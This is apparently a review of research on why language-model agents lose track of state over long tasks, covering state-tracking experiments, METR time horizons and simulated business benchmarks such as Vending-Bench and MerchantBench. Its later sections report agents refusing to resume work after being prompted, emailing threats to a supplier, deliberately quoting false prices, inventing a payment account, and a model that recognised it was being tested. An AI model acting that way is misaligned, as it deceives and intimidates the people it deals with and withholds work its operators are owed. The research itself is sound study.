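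Lee works for Attractor Dynamics Inc., and the paper tests Lee's own method. It offers no patent licence and withholds the method's trained components, although Lee has prepared the test documents, most model transcripts and the scoring software for release. The paper also reports results that count against the method. An unnamed small commercial model solved at most one of the five longest documents with the register, because it misread some pairs and often returned the wrong number of lines. The text was also regular enough that a simple pattern-matching program solved all 15 documents without a language model, taking about a quarter of a millisecond for the longest.

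### Why the two sets of results differ

Length does not seem to be the main reason. Lee's reported costs imply very roughly 20,000 to 30,000 tokens for a document of 1,000 swaps, which is within the range where models in the StateBench test fell to chance. A StateBench problem of 32,000 tokens contains perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 assignments, and each swap takes three assignments because one value must be stored in a temporary variable.

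The choice of models accounts for part of the difference. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were tested on both tasks. Luna failed both, but Opus solved all of Lee's longest documents and fell to chance accuracy on StateBench, which the choice of models does not explain.

The most likely explanation for Opus's result is the amount of reasoning it could do. It used about 25,000 reasoning tokens on each document of 1,000 swaps. Petty and colleagues do not state what token limit they set. Lee reran samples of StateBench with their prompt and a limit of 16,384 output tokens, then gave the two GPT-6 models four times that limit and a high effort setting.

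| Model, level and input length | Correct of 30, limit 16,384 | Replies that hit the limit | Correct of 30, limit 65,536 and high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, self-reference, 32,000 tokens | 17 | 13 | – |
| Opus 5.5, swapping, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 24 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol, self-reference, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swapping, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-reference, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 |
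| GPT-6 Luna, swapping, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Opus got every self-reference problem it finished right, so its score on that task reflected the limit, not its ability to track state. It finished only six swapping problems and got three right, which is too few to tell whether a higher limit would have been enough. Sol and Luna rarely reached the limit but still got almost every problem wrong, and raising it hardly helped.

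It is less clear why GPT-6.1 Sol solved the room documents when GPT-6 Sol failed StateBench, because both the model and the format had changed. Lee's lists may be easier to work through because each line states a complete swap and has its own number, much like the labels Kraus and colleagues recommend. StateBench spreads a swap over three lines and may put filler between them. Petty and colleagues found that pretrained models did far better on some formats of the same problem than on others, though they reported this for smaller models.

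When Lee let the models write and run a program, they solved 24 to 30 of the 30 problems in each row of the table. With the register, they solved 29 or 30. Failures on long lists therefore need not limit an agent that can run code, provided it does so and reads the events correctly.

### One misread event

A system that reads nearly every event correctly can still have the wrong account of the state for most of a task. Lee also built a version of the register for much longer sequences. It used Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, the small model that could not combine two rearrangements, with a trained component that read each event from the model's internal activations. In a first test, this system read every event correctly in 299 sequences of 43,687 events each.

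Lee then repeated the test with 299 new sequences on another machine. The system misread one event out of about 13 million, event 278 of one sequence. It read every later event in that sequence correctly, and the register calculated exactly, but the arrangement was wrong from event 278 onward, at 43,410 positions in all. Lee does not know what caused the misreading.

Skipping doubtful events makes tracking less accurate, because a missed swap does as much lasting damage as a misread one. In an earlier pilot, it cut the share of correct final answers from 80% to at most 1.5%. It is better for the register to keep several possible arrangements when a reading is doubtful, as a belief state would, until an external check shows which is right.

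Lee tried this on recorded runs that contained 24 misreadings. A register that always accepted the likeliest reading gave a wrong arrangement at 89,964 positions. One that kept the alternatives never presented a wrong arrangement as certain, and the true arrangement was always among those it kept. However, without external fixes it was uncertain at 74% to 99.7% of the positions in long sequences. The method also depends on the system's confidence being reliable. In a 25th misreading, which Lee found later, the system was so confident that it kept no alternative. This did no harm only because earlier doubtful readings had made the register uncertain.

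The register cannot help if the events are hard to read. Lee tested a model trained to read comments from software issue trackers and work out what had changed. The model identified the recorded value for 69% of 500 loosely worded comments, compared with 61% for a method based only on how often each value occurred. On questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 95% without the register and 86% with it.

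## Controlled tests of long step-by-step execution

The compounding of errors that limits how long a list of swaps a model can follow applies to any task in which every step has to be right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The longest task that a model can complete with probability s is therefore

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

The 50% horizon is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Requiring a 99% chance of success shortens the horizon to one step at p = 0.99 and ten at p = 0.999.

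People have drawn opposite lessons from this formula. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions and declared on a slide that models which write one token after another are doomed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy also compound. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 barely shows on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

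The formula assumes that p is the same at every step regardless of what happened before, that the model never repairs an error, and that every step is necessary. Many tasks contain unnecessary steps. If only 8% of steps are necessary, as was typical of Petty and colleagues' overwriting problems, a model with p at 0.99 has a 50% horizon of about 860 steps instead of 69.

Correcting errors also lengthens the horizon. If a check catches and corrects nine in ten errors before they do harm, a p of 0.99 works like 0.999. Constant testing served as this kind of check in some very large software rewrites. Finding out whether p stays the same is harder, because it requires data on tasks of many lengths.

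### A constant risk of failure

The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long the agent can work by itself, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

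Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25.

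Ord found that this curve, with one adjustable parameter, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. One would expect a constant hazard if a task consists of many subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole task. Ord thought it also suggested that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant hazard rate would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% at 12 hours, whereas a constant hazard rate would give 0.4% at 12 hours, after eight half-lives. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but notes that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

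In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The reason was a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Fits to METR's data gave a k below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The choice of curve matters most when high reliability is required. The 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under a Weibull curve as under METR's curve, and Ord says we cannot tell from the data which curve is right.

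### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The hazard can appear to fall across a set of tasks even if it is constant within each one, so the curve does not show that an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. Suppose that, for some agent, half of the tasks at each length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent then completes 73% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that matched the one-hour figure would give only 8% at eight hours. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from tasks with the 16-hour half-life.

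Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this can happen with any curve of the type METR fits whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The hazard could even rise within each task. METR's figures suggest that task difficulty varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

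Running the same task twice can help distinguish a hazard that rises within tasks from a mixture of constant hazards. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This holds for any constant hazard, so it also holds for a mixture of them. If the hazard rises within tasks, two successes at length t are as likely as one success at some length shorter than 2t. Zhao found that, for the most capable models in METR's data, this length was typically about 1.3t in the first release and 1.4t in the second.

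In the first release, the estimates for each of the five most capable models ruled out a hazard that is constant or falling on average. This result rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that runs of the same task are independent. In the second release, the result was weaker, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. No reliable estimate for any model showed a falling hazard.

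Even the stronger result may arise either because errors compound within a task or because tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks of two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

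### METR's latest figures

By early 2026, METR's tasks were barely hard enough to measure the leading models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) reports on a longer set of tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025 the doubling time was seven months. The new set also includes open-ended work, on which models did less well. Newsroom America's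 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

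These figures show how far agents get, but researchers cannot tell from a whole-task success rate which step failed or whether the agent had lost track of the situation by then. To find out, they need a task in which they can check every step.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Longer versions differ only in the number of turns.

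The researchers measured task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistakes so far, and turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the latest addition is right even if the total was already wrong. Turn accuracy therefore measures how often new errors occur, but not how long old ones last. For example, if a model reports 50 when the true total is 40, then correctly adds 7 to get 57, the latest turn counts as correct.

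They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If p were constant, it would have to be at most 0.955, which does not fit a nearly perfect first turn. Turn accuracy did fall as the runs went on.

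### Errors that lead to more errors

The fall could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfect. But when Sinha and colleagues inserted more mistakes into the history, accuracy fell in all of these models, including the largest. They call this self-conditioning, and explain that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. The agents that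 took over from a weaker model and continued its goal drift may have had a similar problem.

In the running total, an old error stays in the sum and also makes the model more likely to make new errors. Navigation errors usually don't have this second effect. A walker who has drifted two metres off course does not take noisier steps because of it.

However, self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% so soon. Until the first mistake, the history contains no mistakes to imitate, so the length of an error-free run depends only on how the model handles a clean history. Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake, when an agent that might have recovered from one error has to deal with several.

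This effect may also occur in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three sets of agent tasks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of cases in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld. These judgements are subjective, and an agent that repeats a mistake may not know a better approach. Only the experiment with inserted errors shows that the mistakes themselves worsen later performance.

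### Reasoning before answering

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trained the models to aim for task success instead of a likely continuation, and because the software removed earlier turns' reasoning from the history. The models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, so the models may have been recalculating the total from the original words, which were still correct.

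Other remedies had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only if the latest total is all it needs. Instructing models to check the previous total and recalculate it if necessary helped the Gemma3 models at first, but then made them run out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among many short answers helped much less than letting the model reason.

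Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models tested failed beyond six words. The table shows results for models that reasoned, and the per-step error rate that would produce each result if errors were equally likely at every step.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
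|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so a model could in theory add a list in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. Reasoning again brought a large improvement.

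These models all date from 2025. Some newer models have done well on a similar but harder task, Lee's five lists of 1,000 room swaps each. But a model that misread one swap in 1,700 would still solve all five lists about 5% of the time.

### When the steps get harder

Accuracy can also fall because later steps are harder. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated three parts of a long task: recognising whether a record has appeared before, processing the current record, and keeping a counter. Only recognition got worse as the task went on. The model was no worse at recognising a record from a given distance, but p still fell as the model had to recognise records from further back. It also more often mistook new records for ones it had already seen.

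The counter made no errors until Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each step, after which it failed in every run. Repeating the rules before each step also led to recognition errors within 25 steps in every run. A list of the records already seen reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. The experiments included Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may be less affected by added text.

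### Losing track of a puzzle

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested how complicated a state an agent can track, using states more complex than a single running total. In their main environment, the agent moves objects between rooms, containers and slots in a required order. A simulator records the true state after every action.

At each step, the model chooses an action based on a written record of the state, then updates the record in a separate call after seeing the result. A third call checks the action for mistakes but cannot change anything. Because the record has a fixed format, the researchers could compare it with the true state item by item. They mention several earlier studies that also checked an agent's stated picture of the world, but none that measured whether the picture or the actions failed first.

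The main grid varied two properties of the puzzle. State size, the number of rooms, containers and items to track, was 5, 10, 20 or 40. State dependency, the number of conditions that link each subgoal to the current state, was 1, 2, 4 or 6. Each of the 16 combinations had 100 runs of at most 40 steps.

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every puzzle of size 5. At size 10 its success depended on the number of conditions, and at size 20 and above it solved none. A finer scan with one condition per subgoal put the boundary at about size 14. In a second environment, with locked doors and keys, size and dependency both affected success. In a third, where the agent had to call tools in a workable order, success began to fall even at size 5.

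Song and Cai also varied other factors separately. Task length and the form of the observations had significant effects, but the number of available actions had no clear effect. They varied how often the state changed too, but did not formally test its effect.

The paper's figures do not support the claim in its abstract that stronger models reach the boundary later. The boundary was at about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o, and Haiku 4.5 is newer than both. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025 in one harness, so the results are weak evidence of the limits of current agents.

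### The record fails before the actions

Song and Cai examined failed runs near the boundary to find out what went wrong. They considered the state lost once the agent's record, averaged over a few steps, matched less than half of the true state. They considered action to have failed at the first move that was impossible in the true state, such as taking an object from a container that no longer held it.

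The record failed first in 71–78% of these runs, depending on the model and environment. The record and the action failed at the same step in 22–26%, and the action failed first in at most 3%. The median gap was two steps in every case. In the main environment, Haiku's record matched 84% of the true state three steps before the first impossible move, 68% two steps before, 51% one step before, and 39% at the move.

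This is strong evidence that, at least in these runs, the agent was acting sensibly on an inaccurate record. The test for a lost state was demanding, since a single wrong item can make a move impossible. But the figures cover only runs in which both failures occurred, so they leave out any run that failed through poor planning with an accurate record. The researchers also didn't restore the correct state partway through to see whether the agent would recover. Because the gap was short, a monitor comparing the record with the true state would typically have had only two steps to intervene.

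### Whether compounding explains the cliff

Song and Cai argue that accumulating errors would make success decline gradually, so a sudden drop points to a limit on how much state the agent can maintain. They use "phase transition" loosely, for a steep fall in success across a grid of settings, and do not claim that it follows the physics of actual phase transitions.

With a constant p, the decline is gradual. If an agent completes a task with probability q, it completes one twice as long with probability q². The difference between q and q² is greatest when q is one half, so doubling the length lowers the success rate by at most 25 percentage points. Success falls from 90% to 10% only when the task is about 22 times as long. The same limit applies to state size if each item adds the same small, independent risk. Song and Cai count a decline as a cliff only if there is evidence of a drop of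 more than 30 points between neighbouring settings, and the sizes on their grid double each time. A fixed risk per item therefore cannot produce such a cliff.

An apparent collapse in the final score may come from a modest, gradual decline in p, the accuracy per step, because the loss compounds across steps. Over 40 steps, success falls from 90% to 10% if p falls from 99.7% to 94.4%.

For Haiku, the loss per step was probably larger. Solving all 100 puzzles in one cell of the grid suggests a true success rate of at least 97%, and solving none suggests at most 3%. If every run took 40 steps and any error made the run fail, the error rate per step must have risen from less than 0.08% at size 5 to more than 8% at size 20, a hundredfold increase for a state four times as large. A capacity limit could explain this increase, but so could compounding errors, because the agent builds each new record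 from the previous one. The step limit may also have contributed if larger puzzles needed more moves.

The choice of environment may exaggerate how common such cliffs are. Song and Cai chose the puzzle for their main tests because it was the only candidate to meet all their criteria in a pilot study, including a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring levels of dependency.

Steep falls also occur when only the length changes. Hou and Zhou (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave models repetitive tasks such as replacing letters in a string by a fixed rule. The chance of getting a whole sequence of N items right followed

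exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where β₀ is the initial error rate and α is the factor by which errors build up. If α is 1, this is ordinary compounding with a constant p. With β₀ at 0.001 and α at 1.01, the chance is 77% for 100 items, 23% for 200 and 0.3% for 300. Someone who tested the model only on 100 items and assumed a constant p would expect it to get 300 right about 45% of the time.

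## Agents running a simulated business for a year

An agent that runs a vending machine has much the same job as the warehouse agent with its lamps. It orders goods, records deliveries, restocks and keeps track of money. None of this is difficult for a day. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could keep doing it for months. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses.

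The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by email. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from price, season, weather and the day of the week. Goods reach the agent's storage room a few days after it orders them. The agent must then tell a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker, to put them in the machine. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time.

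A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens at each step, but it can save notes and look them up later. Its score is its net worth at the end, which counts cash and the wholesale value of unsold stock.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the nine models, finishing with an average of $2,218 over five runs. A person finished with $844 in a single run. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

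### A delivery that had not arrived

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It began to fail when the agent wrongly believed that an order had arrived, and Backlund and Petersson found that runs usually failed this way. The agent receives an email with an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date it assumes that the goods are in storage, though they may not arrive until later in the day. When the agent asks the sub-agent to restock the machine, the sub-agent reports an error because there are no goods to load.

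The agent could have checked the storage room again that evening, but instead it concluded that the system had broken down. It also mistakenly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the simulation ends early only after ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives, and finally announced that it was closing the business.

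The business was still open in the simulation, so the $2 fee kept coming out of the account. The agent mistook the fees for theft and reported them to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness prompted it to continue, it refused, replying that "the business is dead". By its own tally, it had lost $24 and had $476 left. It never resumed work in the almost 700 messages that remained in the run.

The first error would have lasted only a few hours, because the goods were on their way. The false belief that the business had closed did far more damage, because it changed how the agent interpreted later observations. A routine fee was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent was so sure it had closed that it interpreted the fee as a crime.

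An agent with a belief state would have handled the restocking error differently. A late parcel and a broken system would both produce the same error message, so the message isn't evidence for one over the other, and the agent should have kept believing whichever explanation was more likely beforehand. That was a late parcel, since late parcels are much more common than broken systems.

Other models responded differently to the same mistake. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text. For about 1,300 messages, it kept writing that it was moving on to the next day, but simulated time did not advance. Gemini 1.5 Pro put its remaining balance at a few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

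Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before an order arrived, and never checked again, so it continued to treat the storage as empty after the delivery. It accused the wholesaler of keeping its money and emailed new threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up in one run but recovered hundreds of messages later. It reread a delivery email it had already seen and noticed that the wholesaler had sent it after the failed attempt to restock. The agent tried again, filled the machine and made some sales. It had this evidence for most of the time it was idle.

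### Whether a full context window was to blame

To test whether the agents failed because their context was full, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its 30,000-token window filled up.

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until window full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
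| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.17, but with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Excluding Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose identical average and worst scores suggest a single run, raises the correlation to 0.81. Even a high correlation would not show that full windows cause failures, because a model that writes little each day takes more days to fill its window and also gets through more days before it reaches the message limit.

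Sonnet went on selling for an average of 51 days after its context window was full, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled. Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger windows. All the models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, so none was near its technical limit.

These results rule out the simplest explanation, that an agent works well until its window fills and then breaks down. Forgetting is still possible, because each new message pushes an old one out of a full window, and an important fact may be lost at any point after that. But forgetting does not explain the delivery mistake, because the agents remembered the expected date and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Their histories were also filling up with their own failed attempts, and models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total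 test became less accurate after seeing their own errors.

### A harder second version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaces the message limit with a simulated year, which takes an agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Deliveries can now be late, and a reliable supplier can go out of business. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. The agent's score is the money in its account at the end of the year, so unsold stock does not count.

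*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports scores for three more models, posted the day after that leaderboard's September version. The top seven models across both sources are listed below, with each score averaged over five or six runs.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
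| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to the research group Epoch AI. The $63,000 estimate is not the result of a person playing the simulation. Astra made about a quarter of that amount.

The best models no longer collapse the way Sonnet did in 2025. According to Andon Labs, they tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. But models still make smaller errors of the old kind. In September 2026, Andon Labs wrote that they "misremember prices all the time".

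Some newer models have also done worse than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that often left its machine mostly empty and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. It rewrote its strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". Keeping two notes on the same subject is risky because the agent may update one and later read the other.

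Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At "Max" it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens, and the harness compacted its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost useful facts in these compactions. This is plausible but unproven, because the effort setting also changes how the model thinks. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs repeated the comparison with Claude Fable 5, which scored about the same at every setting.

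### Bad judgement or a bad record

A low balance can result from bad bargaining as well as from losing track of stock. Suppose two agents each run a machine that takes $50 on any day it has goods to sell and costs $2 a day in fees, even when empty. The first agent keeps perfect records but bargains badly and pays $25 for a day's goods, so it makes $23 a day, or $8,395 in a year. The second pays only $15, but its machine is empty for 104 days because the agent has wrongly recorded it as full. It makes $8,405. Their scores are almost the same, although the first agent needs to negotiate better and the second needs to check its machine.

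Opus 4.8's empty machine could have resulted from either state drift or poor judgement. Its high prices were poor judgement, because the model could see that sales had stopped but still refused to lower them, justifying this in its reasoning as "premium positioning". Its payments to fraudulent wholesalers are harder to classify than its prices, since an agent may misjudge a supplier's honesty without having lost track of anything it once knew.

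An agent can even do badly because of a true belief. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November. The model knew it was being tested and recalled details from the original paper. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was an exam question, and it was partly right, since the designers had built in both kinds of trouble. But its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly.

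A false statement, like a low balance, is not reliable evidence that an agent's tracked state has drifted. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier what its previous distributor had charged, giving every price as about 21% below the real one. The model's reasoning shows that it calculated the false prices on purpose. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the reasoning shows that the model made it up or the true figure was in the model's context at the time. The second condition is imperfect because models sometimes fail to use a fact in their context, as they did in Fan and colleagues' tests.

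The best way to detect state drift would be to compare the agent's record with the simulator's. The simulator records how many cans are in the machine, so a researcher could have the agent write down its own count every day, much as Song and Cai did with their puzzle. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates a year on a Chinese online marketplace, helps in part by separately scoring negotiation, fraud avoidance, cash management, efficiency, execution and learning over time. Those scores would distinguish an agent that bargains badly from one whose machine is empty, but they would not necessarily show why the machine was empty.

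### An online shop with delayed consequences

In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), models run an online shop for 365 simulated days. The simulation uses 98,843 real products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace, and the agent can act every 12 hours. The shop passes each order straight to a supplier, so the agent has no stock to track, but it must keep track of orders in progress. A product can sell well for days before refunds, fines and bad reviews reveal that it is faulty.

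The researchers ran each of eight models three times in each of two harnesses, for 48 runs in all. The ReAct harness offered little beyond the shop's own 26 tools, while Hermes added code execution, planning tools, persistent memory and a way to save procedures. On average, agents in Hermes ended with 53% more than agents in ReAct.

The best combination was Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, which finished with an average of 59,460 yuan. Three people with no experience of e-commerce averaged 217,610 yuan, so the best agent reached 27.3% of the human result. The standard deviation across that agent's runs was 55% of its average. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than a simple program that dropped unsold or troubled products and replaced them with items from a daily market report. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which both have newer versions now.

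Shi and colleagues describe several kinds of failure but do not count how often each occurred. Some agents gradually stopped managing the shop. Others did little except react to supplier problems, or kept a policy after the evidence no longer supported it. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns.

Inactivity doesn't explain the whole gap between agents and people. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct acted in at least 99% of its turns in every 30-day period and made nearly as many tool calls as the human participants, but still ended with only 19% of their average. Part of the human advantage was commercial skill. As their cash grew, people experimented with more expensive products and went back to cheaper ones when the experiments failed.

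### Mistakes that the agents wrote down

Two of the failures in MerchantBench clearly involved a mistaken account of the situation, and both involved the agent's memory. On day 282, with 83 days left, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the final day as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in its shop. It realised its mistake only when the simulation continued past day 285. This external correction limited the error to a few days.

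Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more traffic to the rest, although demand for each product was independent of the others. Each removal therefore looked like an improvement, and its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. The task instructions had warned that empty places reduce exposure, but no single event contradicted this belief as plainly as the calendar had contradicted the wrong end date.

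Hermes puts the agent's saved memories into every prompt, so the model sees a false belief again each time it acts. To keep out stale facts, the harness instructs the model not to save anything that will be out of date within a week. That rule would not have excluded either of these errors, because the end date and the theory about customers both looked like lasting facts and were wrong from the start.

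Labeling memory entries does not solve the problem either, because a label is only as reliable as the check used to assign it. Opus 4.8 made 261 calls to its memory tool across its three Hermes runs and kept dated hypotheses that it marked as validated or rejected. Some memory designs similarly mark facts that newer ones have replaced.

### Real shops

Real shops provide less clear evidence, because nobody has a complete record of the true state. In Project Vend, Anthropic let a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop for its staff. Claudius tracked its stock well and reordered when items ran low. It did worse with payments, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that it had made up, treating the invented detail as a known one. It made a different error with metal cubes, which it sold at a loss because it quoted prices without looking up what they cost.

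Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in technology company offices, with more than 500 customers. The agents running them sometimes gave customers false information about special orders. Andon Labs says this can happen when the correct information no longer fits in the context window, or when the agent does not use a tool to check. The agent usually apologised and corrected itself when challenged, but by then it had already misled someone. The report gives examples but no error rates.

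The costliest example began as bad judgement. An agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him use some of the credit to pay the $1,000. It subtracted his purchases correctly and told him that he had $48,987 left. Later, the agent reported the $1,000 to Andon Labs as a major cash injection, although the business seems to have received no cash from the sale, so by then its account of the business was apparently wrong as well.

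Sales and profits from real businesses are as hard to interpret as scores in a simulation. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's offices whose AI manager went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, but it could have bought all of these while tracking its stock correctly. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent and run their own businesses. By early December 2026 it listed 15 online shops, which had all lost money and made at most four sales each, but a new shop with few customers can lose money even if its records are perfect.

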